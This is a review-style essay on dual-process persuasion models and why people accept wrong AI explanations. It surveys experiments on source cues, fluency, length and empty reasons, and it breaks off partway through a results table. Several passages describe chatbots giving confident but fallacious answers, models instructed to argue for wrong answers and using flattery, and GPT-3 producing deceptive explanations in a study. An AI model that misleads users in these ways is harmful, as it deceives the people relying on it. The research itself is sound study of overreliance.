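# Dual-process persuasion models and the acceptance of AI explanations

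## The two persuasion models and how they tell cues from arguments

Dual-process models of persuasion are theories in social psychology about how people accept or reject claims. The two best known, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, date from around 1980. Psychologists developed them to explain why a message sometimes persuades through its reasoning and sometimes through the standing or charm of the person delivering it. A similar question arises with chatbots and other AI systems, which usually give reasons for their answers. These reasons, called AI explanations here, support the answer but may not reflect how the system produced it.

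Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. The term covers both users who skim the explanation and trust the machine and users who work through the reasons and find them convincing. The two models offer a way to tell these cases apart.

In an invented example, a woman tests positive on a screening test and asks a chatbot how likely she is to have the disease. She mentions that the disease affects one person in 1,000, and that the test gives the right result for 99% of people with the disease and 99% of people without it. The chatbot answers 99%. It explains, in four numbered steps and without hedging, that published trials have established the test's accuracy, that 99% accuracy means 99 right results in every 100, that her result is one of those 100, and that it is therefore 99% likely to be right.

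The correct figure is about 9%. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. But 999 of the 99,900 healthy people test positive too, so only 99 of the 1,098 positive results belong to people who are ill. Every premise in the chatbot's explanation is true. The conclusion does not follow from them, because a test can be right for 99% of everyone who takes it and still be wrong for most of those who test positive. (A current chatbot would probably get so familiar a problem right. The case is useful because the flaw is easy to state.)

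A cue is a feature that can sway judgment without any assessment of the arguments. The cues here are the numbered steps, the fluent prose, the confident tone, the length, and the fact that the answer comes from a well-known system. The arguments are the claim about 99 results in 100 and the inference from that claim to her own result. The mention of published trials works as a cue if she thinks "there were trials, so it must be right", but as part of the argument if she asks what the trials measured.

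### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but vary in how much work they are willing or able to do to reach them. They call this work elaboration, meaning how much a person thinks about the parts of a message that bear on whether its claim is true. Elaboration runs along a continuum, from giving the content no thought to examining every argument and fitting the conclusions into existing beliefs. In their example, the US Treasury Secretary proposes raising taxes. One person goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new system, while another supports the plan because he trusts the Secretary, or rejects it because he opposes any tax increase.

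A person's position on the continuum depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises when a topic has consequences for the person, and it is generally higher in people with a strong need for cognition, a measurable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on distraction, the clarity of the message and what the person already knows. High elaboration requires both, so a motivated person who lacks the knowledge may have to rely on cues such as the credibility of the source. The woman with the test result could easily be in this position. She has every reason to care about the answer, but she may not know what to check if she has never seen a problem of this kind.

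On the central route, people accept or reject a claim after thinking about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues and think little about the arguments. O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, describes the routes as idealised extremes, so people at middling levels of elaboration can be expected to use a mixture of both. As elaboration rises, the arguments have more influence and the cues have less.

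A person can think hard and still take the peripheral route. Petty and Cacioppo describe a listener who notices that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, infers that the speaker must be credible, and accepts the message for that reason. This takes some thought, but none of it concerns the merits of the proposal. By the same standard, a user who spends ten minutes reading about the company behind a chatbot and then accepts its 99% has taken the peripheral route. This may be reasonable. O'Keefe argues that people have limited capacity for scrutiny, and that relying on an apparent expert can be a rational way to handle questions they don't scrutinize.

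Petty and Cacioppo also predict that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more reliably than attitudes formed from cues. If this carries over to factual answers, a user who reasoned her way to 99% will be harder to correct than one who took the figure on trust.

### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, made a similar distinction at about the same time. Her systematic processing corresponds to the central route. Heuristic processing is the closest counterpart of the peripheral route, but it is narrower. It requires the person to apply a learned rule of thumb to an easily noticed cue. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, give the examples "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength".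 The peripheral route also includes cases where the person applies no rule, as when pleasant music makes a product more appealing.

Chaiken warned in 1980 that people who rely too heavily on simple rules will sometimes accept conclusions they would have correctly rejected had they examined the arguments, and will sometimes reject conclusions they should have accepted. She asked when people would make the effort to examine the arguments instead.

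The model combines two principles. Under the least effort principle, people prefer heuristic processing, the less demanding mode of thinking, when other things are equal. The sufficiency principle limits this preference. In any situation, a person has an actual level of confidence in her judgment and a desired level, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood call the sufficiency threshold. She makes an effort only while her actual confidence is below the threshold. If heuristics cannot raise it enough, she turns to systematic processing and continues, as far as her capacity allows, until her confidence reaches the threshold.

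On a confidence scale from 0 to 100, with invented numbers, a user who is idly curious about screening tests might be content with 60. A fluent answer from a well-known chatbot brings her to 70, so she never examines the reasons. A woman asking about her own result might want 90. The same cues bring her only to 70, so she turns to the four steps. Anything that raises desired confidence or lowers actual confidence should widen the gap between them, so a believable warning that the chatbot makes mistakes should widen it, as higher stakes would.

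The threshold is a level of confidence, though, and a bad argument can raise her confidence enough to reach it. If the four steps seem convincing, her confidence rises from 70 to 90 and she stops, having processed the message systematically but arrived at the wrong figure.

Maheswaran and Chaiken tested the sufficiency principle by varying how important people thought their task was and whether a cue agreed with the message it accompanied. People who thought the task important did a great deal of systematic processing in either case. Those who thought it unimportant did so only when cue and message clashed, presumably because the clash lowered their actual confidence below the level they wanted. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, interpret earlier research on intelligent systems similarly. They suggest that people understand a system through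 the peripheral route while it meets their expectations, and engage in central processing only when it violates them. On this account, a wrong answer that looks just like the right ones would not prompt central processing.

Both principles originally concerned people who want to be accurate. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a later extension to people who want to defend a position they already hold or make a good impression on someone. These people may also think hard, but they do so selectively and usually without noticing, so thinking more does not always make people more impartial. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, too, elaboration can be relatively objective or relatively biased.

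### The final-exam experiment

Researchers cannot directly observe which route a person takes, so they have to infer it. Much of the later work follows a design that Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) devised for this purpose in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. In their study, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listened to a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. The students believed they were helping to rate the recordings for broadcast quality.

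The experimenters varied three things independently. They told half of the students that the university was considering changes for the following year, and the other half that the changes would come in ten years, when the exam could no longer affect them. They attributed the proposal either to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or to a class at a local high school. They also used either strong or weak arguments. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, while a weak one was that a friend of the author's had taken the exam and now held a prestigious academic post. Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length, and the same man read all of them.

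The students then gave their own opinion of the exam. The table lists their average attitudes on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more agreement. Eighteen students who heard no message averaged −.18.

| Exam would start | Expert source, strong arguments | Expert source, weak arguments | Non-expert source, strong arguments | Non-expert source, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year (high relevance) | .64 | −.38 | .61 | −.58 |
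| In ten years (low relevance) | .40 | .25 | −.12 | −.64 |

When the exam would affect the students themselves, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 points, averaged over the two sources, while the expert source, the Carnegie Commission, beat the high-school class by only about 0.1. For these students, a high-school class with strong arguments was almost as persuasive as the Commission. When the exam was ten years off, the gap between sources grew to about 0.7 and the gap between arguments shrank to about 0.3.

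Petty and colleagues concluded that the pattern came from how the students evaluated the arguments. Memory does not explain it, because relevance had no effect on how many arguments the students could recall, and students who recalled more of them did not agree more.

The evidence on sources is somewhat weaker than the evidence on arguments. The interaction between relevance and source expertise was only narrowly significant at the .05 level. The source labels also had a fairly small effect on how expert the speaker seemed. On an 11-point scale, the students rated the expert source's qualifications at 6.8 and the non-expert's at 5.7. Argument strength had a much larger effect on the same rating, which rose from 4.9 for weak arguments to 7.6 for strong ones. The students were evidently judging the speaker's expertise partly from what he said, so the two manipulations were not entirely separate.

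The pattern also appears outside exams. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found it with magazine advertisements endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Argument strength had more effect on students who were highly involved with the product, and the choice of endorser had more effect on those who were not.

Chaiken's own experiments, a year earlier, gave weaker evidence for the same pattern. In one, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which an administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either six arguments or two. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability had no reliable effect on them. Students who expected to discuss something else responded to his likability but not reliably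 to the number of arguments. But the interactions that would confirm a real difference between the two groups were not significant. A second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, produced a significant interaction. Students with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one. Those with more at stake showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, but it was not reliable.

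Petty and colleagues also objected that the number of arguments, which Chaiken had varied, may itself be a cue, since a listener can notice that a speaker has many arguments without thinking about any of them. They therefore held the number at eight and varied the quality. Studies of chatbots that compare long explanations with short ones have the same problem. If users accept more answers when the explanation has six steps instead of two, they may have considered the extra steps or only noticed that there were more of them.

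### Reading the route from acceptance rates

Researchers can use the logic of the final-exam experiment to tell which route people are taking. If argument strength affects agreement more as personal relevance rises, people are taking the central route when the topic is relevant. If the source affects agreement more as relevance falls, they are taking the peripheral route when the topic is not relevant. Both tests compare the sizes of these effects rather than the overall level of agreement.

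Applied to the screening test, this design would show every participant the same wrong answer, 99%. Some would be told that it came from a well-known hospital's system, and others that it came from a student's hobby project. Some would get the strong reasons, which are the four steps above, and others would get weak ones, such as that someone on a forum tested positive and did turn out to be ill. Half of the participants would be offered a bonus for the right answer. The percentages below, for how many accept the 99%, are invented.

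| Motivation | Hospital system, strong reasons | Hospital system, weak reasons | Hobby project, strong reasons | Hobby project, weak reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 71% | 64% | 45% | 36% |
| High | 75% | 34% | 70% | 27% |

In the low-motivation row, switching the source from the hobby project to the hospital adds 27 percentage points on average, and switching from weak to strong reasons adds 8, as would be expected if participants took the peripheral route. In the high-motivation row, the same changes add 6 and 42 points respectively, as would be expected from the central route. If motivated participants still relied on cues, perhaps because they did not know how to check the reasoning, the second row would look much like the first.

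Participants who are trying hard accept the wrong answer at almost the same overall rate as those who are not, 51.5% against 54%. But among those who receive the strong reasons, acceptance rises with motivation, from 58% to 72.5%. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that motivation has almost no effect, and would miss that it changed the basis on which people accept the answer.

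The column for the hospital's system with strong reasons covers the case most like a commercial chatbot, which has a familiar name and gives plausible reasons in good prose. The figures in that column are 71% and 75%, so a high rate of overreliance in that condition fits either route about equally well. To find out which route produced it, a study would need to vary the source and the reasons separately, and vary motivation as well.

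The diagnostic depends on how the effects compare at low and high elaboration. O'Keefe stresses that neither model requires argument quality to have no effect at low elaboration, or credibility to have none at high elaboration. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues have less influence as scrutiny increases, whereas in the heuristic-systematic model the effects of cues and arguments can add together, so a motivated person may respond to both the source and the reasons. A source effect that persists among motivated users is therefore weaker evidence against central-route processing than a missing argument effect would be.

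### A strong argument need not be sound

Petty and colleagues chose the arguments for these experiments by pretest. Strong arguments had drawn mainly favourable thoughts from readers, and weak ones mainly counterarguments. Argument quality in this research therefore means how favourable careful readers' thoughts about an argument are. The pretest does not check whether an argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and support its conclusion. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that experimenters may have to fabricate information to obtain strong arguments.

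A fallacious argument can therefore be strong. If careful readers of the chatbot's four steps mostly think "yes, that makes sense", the explanation is of high quality by this standard, and the central route leads them to the wrong answer. Petty and Cacioppo compare someone on the central route to a student who has studied for an exam and relates each question to what he knows. They say he is more likely to be right than a student who guesses from the position of the answers, but that nothing guarantees that his answers are correct or his reasoning logical.

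O'Keefe considers the definition indefensible because it refers to no independent standard of good argument. In an earlier book, which *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes, he compared the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers to the finding that bachelors are unmarried. If a supposedly strong argument failed to persuade such readers, the experimenters could always reply that it had not been strong.

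The objection is a fair criticism of the theory, but it is less damaging to the diagnostic. To detect whether people are thinking about the arguments, a researcher needs two messages that careful readers are known to tell apart, and the pretest provides them. Researchers still had to run an experiment to find out whether personal relevance makes ordinary listeners tell them apart too. Under this definition, though, people's response to argument quality doesn't show that they can spot bad reasoning.

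O'Keefe thought the step might be safe in practice, because the strong arguments in the exam studies also looked better by ordinary standards. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* supports him on that point. Two judges assessed 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments using a standard set of critical questions, such as whether some other cause could explain the effect. About 25% of the answers counted against the weak arguments and about 3% against the strong ones.

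The same work then describes an experiment that makes the step look much less safe. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a case for a new oral exam. Every version promised the same benefits, but half gave flawed arguments that the exam would produce them. One text credited the exam with a 34% rise in grades at another university but mentioned that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. Another claim, that the exam led to higher starting salaries for university graduates, rested on a single example from a hotel and catering school. The flaws made no difference to the students' attitudes, even when the exam was due at their own university the following year. Only two of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned a flaw. With 15 readers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on attitudes, but the small sample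 is a less likely explanation for how rarely the students mentioned the flaws.

One explanation comes from Areni and Lutz, who in 1988 divided argument quality into the desirability of a promised consequence and the likelihood that it will follow. When they asked people to rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, the strong and weak ones differed in desirability but not in likelihood. Areni and Lutz suggested that likelihood takes more motivation and ability to judge than desirability, because people have to assess probability and logical coherence. If they are right, students in the exam studies may have reacted largely to whether higher salaries or more anxiety sounded attractive.

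Readers can't tell whether a chatbot's factual answer is correct from how welcome it is. A 9% chance of disease is better news than a 99% chance, but that has no bearing on which number is correct. To judge the answer, readers have to check whether the premises support the number. The classic experiments showed that motivated people respond to argument quality, but they did not test this narrower skill, and the Nijmegen students did badly at it.

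### Four positions on overreliance

The woman's acceptance of the 99% has at least four possible explanations. She may accept it because of where it comes from and how it reads, without thinking much about the reasons. She may think about the reasons and find the fallacy convincing. The source and style may change how she reads the reasons, so that a poor inference looks better than it would from another source. Or she may use cues and arguments alike as evidence from which to draw a conclusion. This fourth explanation follows Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who question the assumption, shared by both models, that persuasion works in two qualitatively different ways.

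## The view that users accept wrong answers because of source and style

The idea that people accept a machine's wrong answers without studying its reasons is older than chatbots. In the 1990s Jaap Dijkstra, of the University of Groningen, applied it to expert systems, which gave advice by running a case through rules collected from human specialists. *On the use of the computerised decision aids* (Dijkstra, 1998) described the expert system as a "persuasive communicator". If a program can persuade people as a speaker does, its users may respond to the program itself and pay little attention to its argument.

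Someone who does this is not necessarily lazy or foolish. The woman with the screening result cannot check everything a chatbot tells her, and most of it is right. On this view, she accepts the 99% because it comes from a capable machine and looks like a good answer, and she would have accepted 9% or 60% about as readily from the same chatbot in the same confident prose.

### Dijkstra's experiments with expert systems

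Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, studied how 84 people judged advice from expert systems and human advisers when the arguments were the same. People thought the expert systems were more objective and rational. They also thought the problem itself was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as production rules, the if-then statements that such programs run on.

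These beliefs about the adviser and the problem need not change agreement. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe the task as a set of logic problems and report that people also agreed more with an argument when they thought an expert system had produced it than when they thought a person had. Since the argument was the same, the extra agreement must have come from the label.

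*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) then used the elaboration likelihood model to explain why people sometimes agree with an expert system that is wrong. Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the incorrect advice every time. They experienced less mental effort, scored lower on recall questions and rated the cases as easier than the 35 who disagreed at least once. Dijkstra concluded that those who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and just trusted the system.

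The finding that half of the participants never rejected a wrong answer is striking, and all three measures fit his conclusion. But the participants' own answers determined which group they were in, so the causation may be reversed. Someone who finds an argument convincing has no reason to keep working on it and will probably remember the case as easy, whereas someone who disagrees has to work out what is wrong and what the answer should be, which takes effort and leaves more to remember. In terms of the heuristic-systematic model, the people who agreed may have read the advice, reached the confidence they wanted and stopped.

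Recall is also a doubtful measure of scrutiny, because in the final-exam experiment it did not rise when students became more sensitive to the quality of the arguments. Dijkstra's results make it likely that the people who always agreed had thought less than the others, but it is hard to say how much less. Comparing people who agreed with people who disagreed also cannot show whether worse arguments would have made the first group less likely to agree.

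### From cue to heuristic to trust

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, give the fullest version of this view. They start from the premise that people's trust in an AI model should depend on its ability, the intentions behind it, and the integrity of the process that produces its output. Users cannot observe these directly, so they have to judge the model from what the interface shows them.

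Some cues in the interface are part of the output, such as a diagnosis or a confidence score. Others come from features meant to make the model more transparent, including accuracy figures and explanations. Still others, such as visual design or the option to customise the system, come from the way people interact with it and may have nothing to do with the quality of the model.

A cue triggers a heuristic that links the cue to trustworthiness, giving the user a quick judgment of how far to trust the system. For instance, a certificate from a regulator can trigger the rule that authorities are usually right. Liao and Sundar use the dual-process models to predict that people are likely to settle for this judgment when they lack the motivation or ability to assess the evidence systematically. Ability includes knowledge of AI, knowledge of the subject and spare mental capacity, so a user can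 care a great deal and still fall back on the heuristic.

Liao and Sundar count the absence of flawed logic as part of an AI model's integrity, and a user who reads the model's explanation closely might find such a flaw. But an explanation can also work as a cue. They describe an "explainability heuristic", which associates the ability to explain an answer with competence, regardless of what the explanation says. They use it to account for earlier findings that explanations lead people to trust AI systems too much. Their worked example is an imaginary symptom checker for patients and their doctors. The same explanation could give the doctor something to check but give the patient only a sign that the system is competent.

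Much of the support for this view comes from research on websites, where people also face more information than they can examine. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people by B. J. Fogg, who identified 18 types of cue that people notice when they judge a site's credibility. People mentioned the look of the design most often. In focus groups with 109 people, Miriam Metzger and colleagues found that users also relied on a site's reputation, other people's recommendations and whether other sites agreed with it.

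Liao and Sundar accept that heuristics can be sound. They call a heuristic "founded" if experience or evidence supports it, and people could hardly manage without such rules. They also draw on signalling theory, according to which a signal is more reliable when it is hard to fake. This suggests why chatbots might cause particular trouble. A person who writes a clear, orderly explanation of a medical statistic has usually had to learn something about medical statistics, so readers who trusted such explanations were often right to do so. A language model can write one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Readers may go on using the rule they learned with human writers, and they cannot tell from the text that it has become less reliable.

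Liao and Sundar's account does not fully explain overreliance, because they deliberately limit it to trust as an attitude towards an AI model. They set aside trust in the company behind the model and what people do with its answers. A user may be wary of chatbots in general and still accept the 99% because the four steps look right to her. Experiments are needed to show whether a given cue makes people accept wrong answers, and the evidence varies considerably between cues.

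### The machine as a source

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. According to Liao and Sundar, people learn it from experience with technology, and it is stronger in some groups than in others. Dijkstra's participants seem to have applied it to expert systems, and recent experiments suggest that many people make a similar assumption about chatbots.

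Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. It always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others.

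When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Reliance tended to be high in the first conversations and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. People would behave this way if they arrived believing that machines are usually right, or if they found the model's arguments convincing until they learned the answer.

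In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues replaced the language model with a human adviser for some participants. People relied on the model 83% of the time and on the human 65% of the time. This gap may reflect better arguments from the model rather than the machine heuristic, because the human advisers were other participants who wrote their own messages. One of them argued for a correct answer with mistaken reasoning. Dijkstra and colleagues kept the argumentation the same, so their experiment is better evidence on this point, although it is older and smaller.

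A further experiment suggests that the label does not fully explain the persuasion. Some participants had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a line stating which answer the LLM assistant considered correct. If people were simply deferring to the machine, the line should have been about as persuasive as the conversation. Jones and colleagues found the conversations substantially more persuasive. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the reasons the model gave and how much from the conversations' length, fluency and friendliness. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, which somewhat favours the cue account, although the models may have given more compliments to people who were already changing their minds.

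Physicians have also shown little preference for machines. In *Do as AI say* (2021), radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human. The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of final diagnoses in either group, but the accuracy of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better.

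Doctors who followed every piece of advice would also do much better when the advice was right, so those last figures don't show that the doctors were weighing the content. The result does count against the idea that an AI label adds credibility beyond that of a human colleague. Both labels might still have added a lot of credibility. To measure how much, researchers would need a source that doctors had reason to doubt, like the high-school class in the final-exam experiment.

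### Conversational tone

An experiment by Maggie Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's manner makes false health information more believable. (Maggie Liao is not Q. Vera Liao, Sundar's co-author on the 2022 paper.) McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the 477 participants thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each chose one prompt from a set, and the chatbot replied with incorrect information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants then judged how credible the chatbot was.

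People who got the more conversational replies were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was blatantly wrong. The researchers think this is because a chatbot that talks like a person weakens what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgment. Sundar also points out that a chatbot's answers seem tailored to the user because they address her specific question.

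This explanation is slightly at odds with Dijkstra's. His participants credited the expert system with the objectivity they expected of a machine, and thought problems were easier when its advice also looked like machine rules. Participants in the chatbot experiment gave more credit to a chatbot that seemed less like a machine. Both explanations can be true, since people may value machines for their objectivity and still see their lack of intuition as a fault. But Sundar's earlier work on websites and other media listed 29 heuristics, and with so many it is easy to find one that fits a result after the fact. The account becomes testable when researchers measure the heuristic itself and check whether it changes with the cue.

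The same experiment varied a verification feature, which let users check whether evidence backed the chatbot's reply. Some participants had no such feature, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to check it, and some had to click the button before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of the participants who could choose whether to check did so.

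Trust may have dropped among people who checked because checking gave them new information about whether the claim had any support. That could have made them more sceptical without their rereading the reply or thinking about its reasons. Where checking was optional, the people who clicked may also have been more doubtful to begin with. These explanations are simpler than the one supporters of the cue account could give, which is that the people who checked had started looking at the evidence while the others were still going by tone. By the sufficiency principle, a believable warning should also have made people examine the reply more carefully. The warning icon may not have done so because people did not notice it, or because they had seen so many such warnings that one more made no difference.

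The experiment used only false health claims, so it shows that a conversational style raises belief in false information. The same style might raise belief in true information by the same amount. If so, it would make people more likely to accept any answer without changing their discrimination, which is their ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Fluency and length

People take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements, such as that Osorno is a city in Chile, in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People more often judged a statement true when it was easy to read. The statements contained no arguments, so the effect cannot have come from thinking about arguments.

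A similar effect is harder to interpret in a chatbot's explanation, because clear prose also makes an argument easier to follow, and so easier to think about. If the woman accepts the four steps when they are in plain English and rejects them when they are clumsy and compressed, the good prose may have reassured her, but it may also have helped her understand the argument, which she then found convincing. The colour of the letters in Reber and Schwarz's experiment could hardly have helped readers understand an argument.

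The evidence on length is closer to ordinary chatbot use. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people judge how likely language models' answers were to be correct. People overestimated the answers' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, as Chaiken's rule that argument length equals argument strength would predict.

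Steyvers and colleagues also changed the explanations so that their wording reflected how confident the model was. People's judgments then came closer to the model's accuracy, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They could have done this without checking any arguments, just by trusting hedged answers less than firm ones. So relying on cues produces overreliance when the cues are unrelated to accuracy, as a uniformly confident tone is, but it need not do so otherwise.

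A medical experiment complicates this view. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports how physicians used three formats of model output in radiology cases: the standard output, a chain of thought leading to a diagnosis, and a differential diagnosis, which lists possible conditions with the most likely first. The table shows how often the physicians followed the model when its diagnosis was wrong. For the differential diagnosis, the figures refer to the first condition on the list.

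| Explanation accompanying the wrong diagnosis | Standard output | Chain of thought | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also wrong | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct | 25.0% | no such cases | 63.3% |

Wrong answers were almost equally persuasive with and without a chain of thought, which suggests that people don't give credit for visible reasoning as such. The list of possible diagnoses had a far larger effect, but it differs in content as well as style. It includes the alternatives the model considered and their ranking, and it resembles the way doctors set out a hard case. The model may also have made errors on different cases in each of the three formats, and some of those cases may have been more deceptive than others.

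The lower row contains a hint that some physicians read the explanations. Physicians followed a wrong diagnosis less often when the explanation beside it was correct, by about 6 points for the standard output and 17 for the list. A correct explanation may have made it easier to see that the diagnosis did not fit. Physicians who ignored the explanations would have had no reason to behave differently, unless the cases themselves differed. The gap between the two formats was larger, at about 49 points when the explanation was also wrong and 38 when it was correct.

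### Empty reasons

If people respond to the presence of a reason alone, an empty reason should work about as well as a real one. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) tested this in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter asked people at a university photocopier to let them go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard that the experimenter was in a rush, and some heard the empty, or "placebic", reason that the experimenter had to make copies. The table shows the share of each group who agreed.

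| Size of the favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a larger favour, only the real reason worked better than giving none. This matches what both dual-process models predict about stakes. People paid attention to what an explanation said when they faced a longer wait, but reacted to its form when they had little to lose.

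Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to AI with a prototype app that recommended food. Thirty people used the app with no explanations, empty ones or real ones. Empty and real explanations produced similar levels of trust, as Liao and Sundar's explainability heuristic would predict. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the similarity is suggestive at best.

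These experiments also differ somewhat from a chatbot's wrong answer. A person can let someone use a photocopier as a courtesy, without believing anything in particular, and a food recommendation is partly a matter of taste. In arguing for 99%, the chatbot makes a definite claim and gives four steps to support it, none of them empty. A reader who would accept an empty reason at a photocopier might still read those steps, and might still be misled by them.

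### Whether a cue effect means that people ignored the reasons

Many of these experiments vary a cue while keeping the content the same or nearly the same. When acceptance rises, the researchers can conclude that the cue made a difference, but they need more evidence to conclude that people did not think about the reasons.

A cue effect is a difference between two acceptance rates, and the lower rate also needs an explanation. In the photocopier experiment, 93% of people granted the small favour after hearing an empty reason, and 60% granted it after hearing none. The empty reason can account for about a third of the agreement in the group that heard it. Suppose 70% of users accept a wrong answer from a friendly chatbot and 50% accept it from a curt one. Friendliness explains 20 percentage points. The other 50 could come from the chatbot's reputation, the length of the answer, or people who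 read the reasons and found them good.

Even the 20 points do not show that anyone skipped the reasons, since people may respond to both a friendly tone and the reasons in the same answer. In a hypothetical extension of the screening-test experiment, every participant sees the wrong answer, 99%, in a friendly or a curt style, with either the four plausible steps or the weak anecdote about someone on a forum. The table gives two possible sets of results, as the percentage of participants who accept the answer.

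| Possible result | Friendly, strong reasons | Friendly, weak reasons | Curt, strong reasons | Curt, weak reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 68% | 50% | 48% |
| B | 80% | 58% | 60% | 38% |

The friendly style adds 20 percentage points in both rows. In row A, stronger reasons add only 2 points, so participants seem to have paid little attention to them. In row B, stronger reasons add 22 points, so at least some participants must have considered the content. A researcher who used only the strong reasons would find the same 20-point effect of style in both cases and could not tell the two apart.

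The experiment on false health claims varied style but, as far as McVerry's account shows, not the strength of the reasons. Dijkstra and colleagues changed the supposed source and kept the argumentation the same. The photocopier experiment varied the content of the reasons. Its results for the small favour resemble row A, but its results for the large favour do not, because compliance was 18 points higher with the real reason than with the empty one.

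Comparing true answers with false ones would not fill the gap. Jones and colleagues found limited evidence that advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, and only among participants who were already very confident in their own answers. People who ignored the arguments would produce this result, but so would people who read an argument and missed what was wrong with it, as the students at Nijmegen did. The invented experiment therefore pairs the four steps with an anecdote that careful readers would recognise as weak. If acceptance does not fall even then, the most likely explanation is that people are not weighing the reasons.

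## The view that users are convinced by flawed arguments

Researchers can test more directly whether people use a chatbot's reasons by giving them the answer without the reasons. If the woman with the screening result accepts the 99% only because of its source, the number alone should convince her about as well as the number with the four steps. If she is weighing the steps, seeing them should make her more likely to accept the number, and worse steps should persuade her less.

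This second account does not require that users reason well. The woman can read all four steps, find nothing untrue in them and still miss the flaw if she does not know that the meaning of a positive result depends on how rare the disease is. Without that knowledge, thinking for another ten minutes might only make the argument more familiar to her.

Jones and colleagues compared full conversations with a single line, and the results favoured this view. But the conversations contained much besides reasons. A cleaner comparison would add only a short explanation to the single line.

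### Verdicts with and without reasons

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of AI verdicts with and without explanations. Participants rated 20 statements, some true and some false, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. About half saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", and the others saw the label followed by an explanation. In both groups, some verdicts were honest and others were deceptive, calling a false statement true or a true one false.

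The team's preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), covers 1,192 participants, of whom 589 rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. The published version focuses on the headline group.

The explanations came from GPT-3, a language model several generations behind current ones. For each statement, the researchers had it complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...", which gave them one honest and one deceptive explanation. They ranked the candidates automatically, kept the best, and checked those for truth and logic. Most were one to three sentences long.

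The table gives the average ratings of headlines that follow from the published regression.

| Headline and verdict | Label only | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, honestly labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, deceptively labelled true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, honestly labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, deceptively labelled false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

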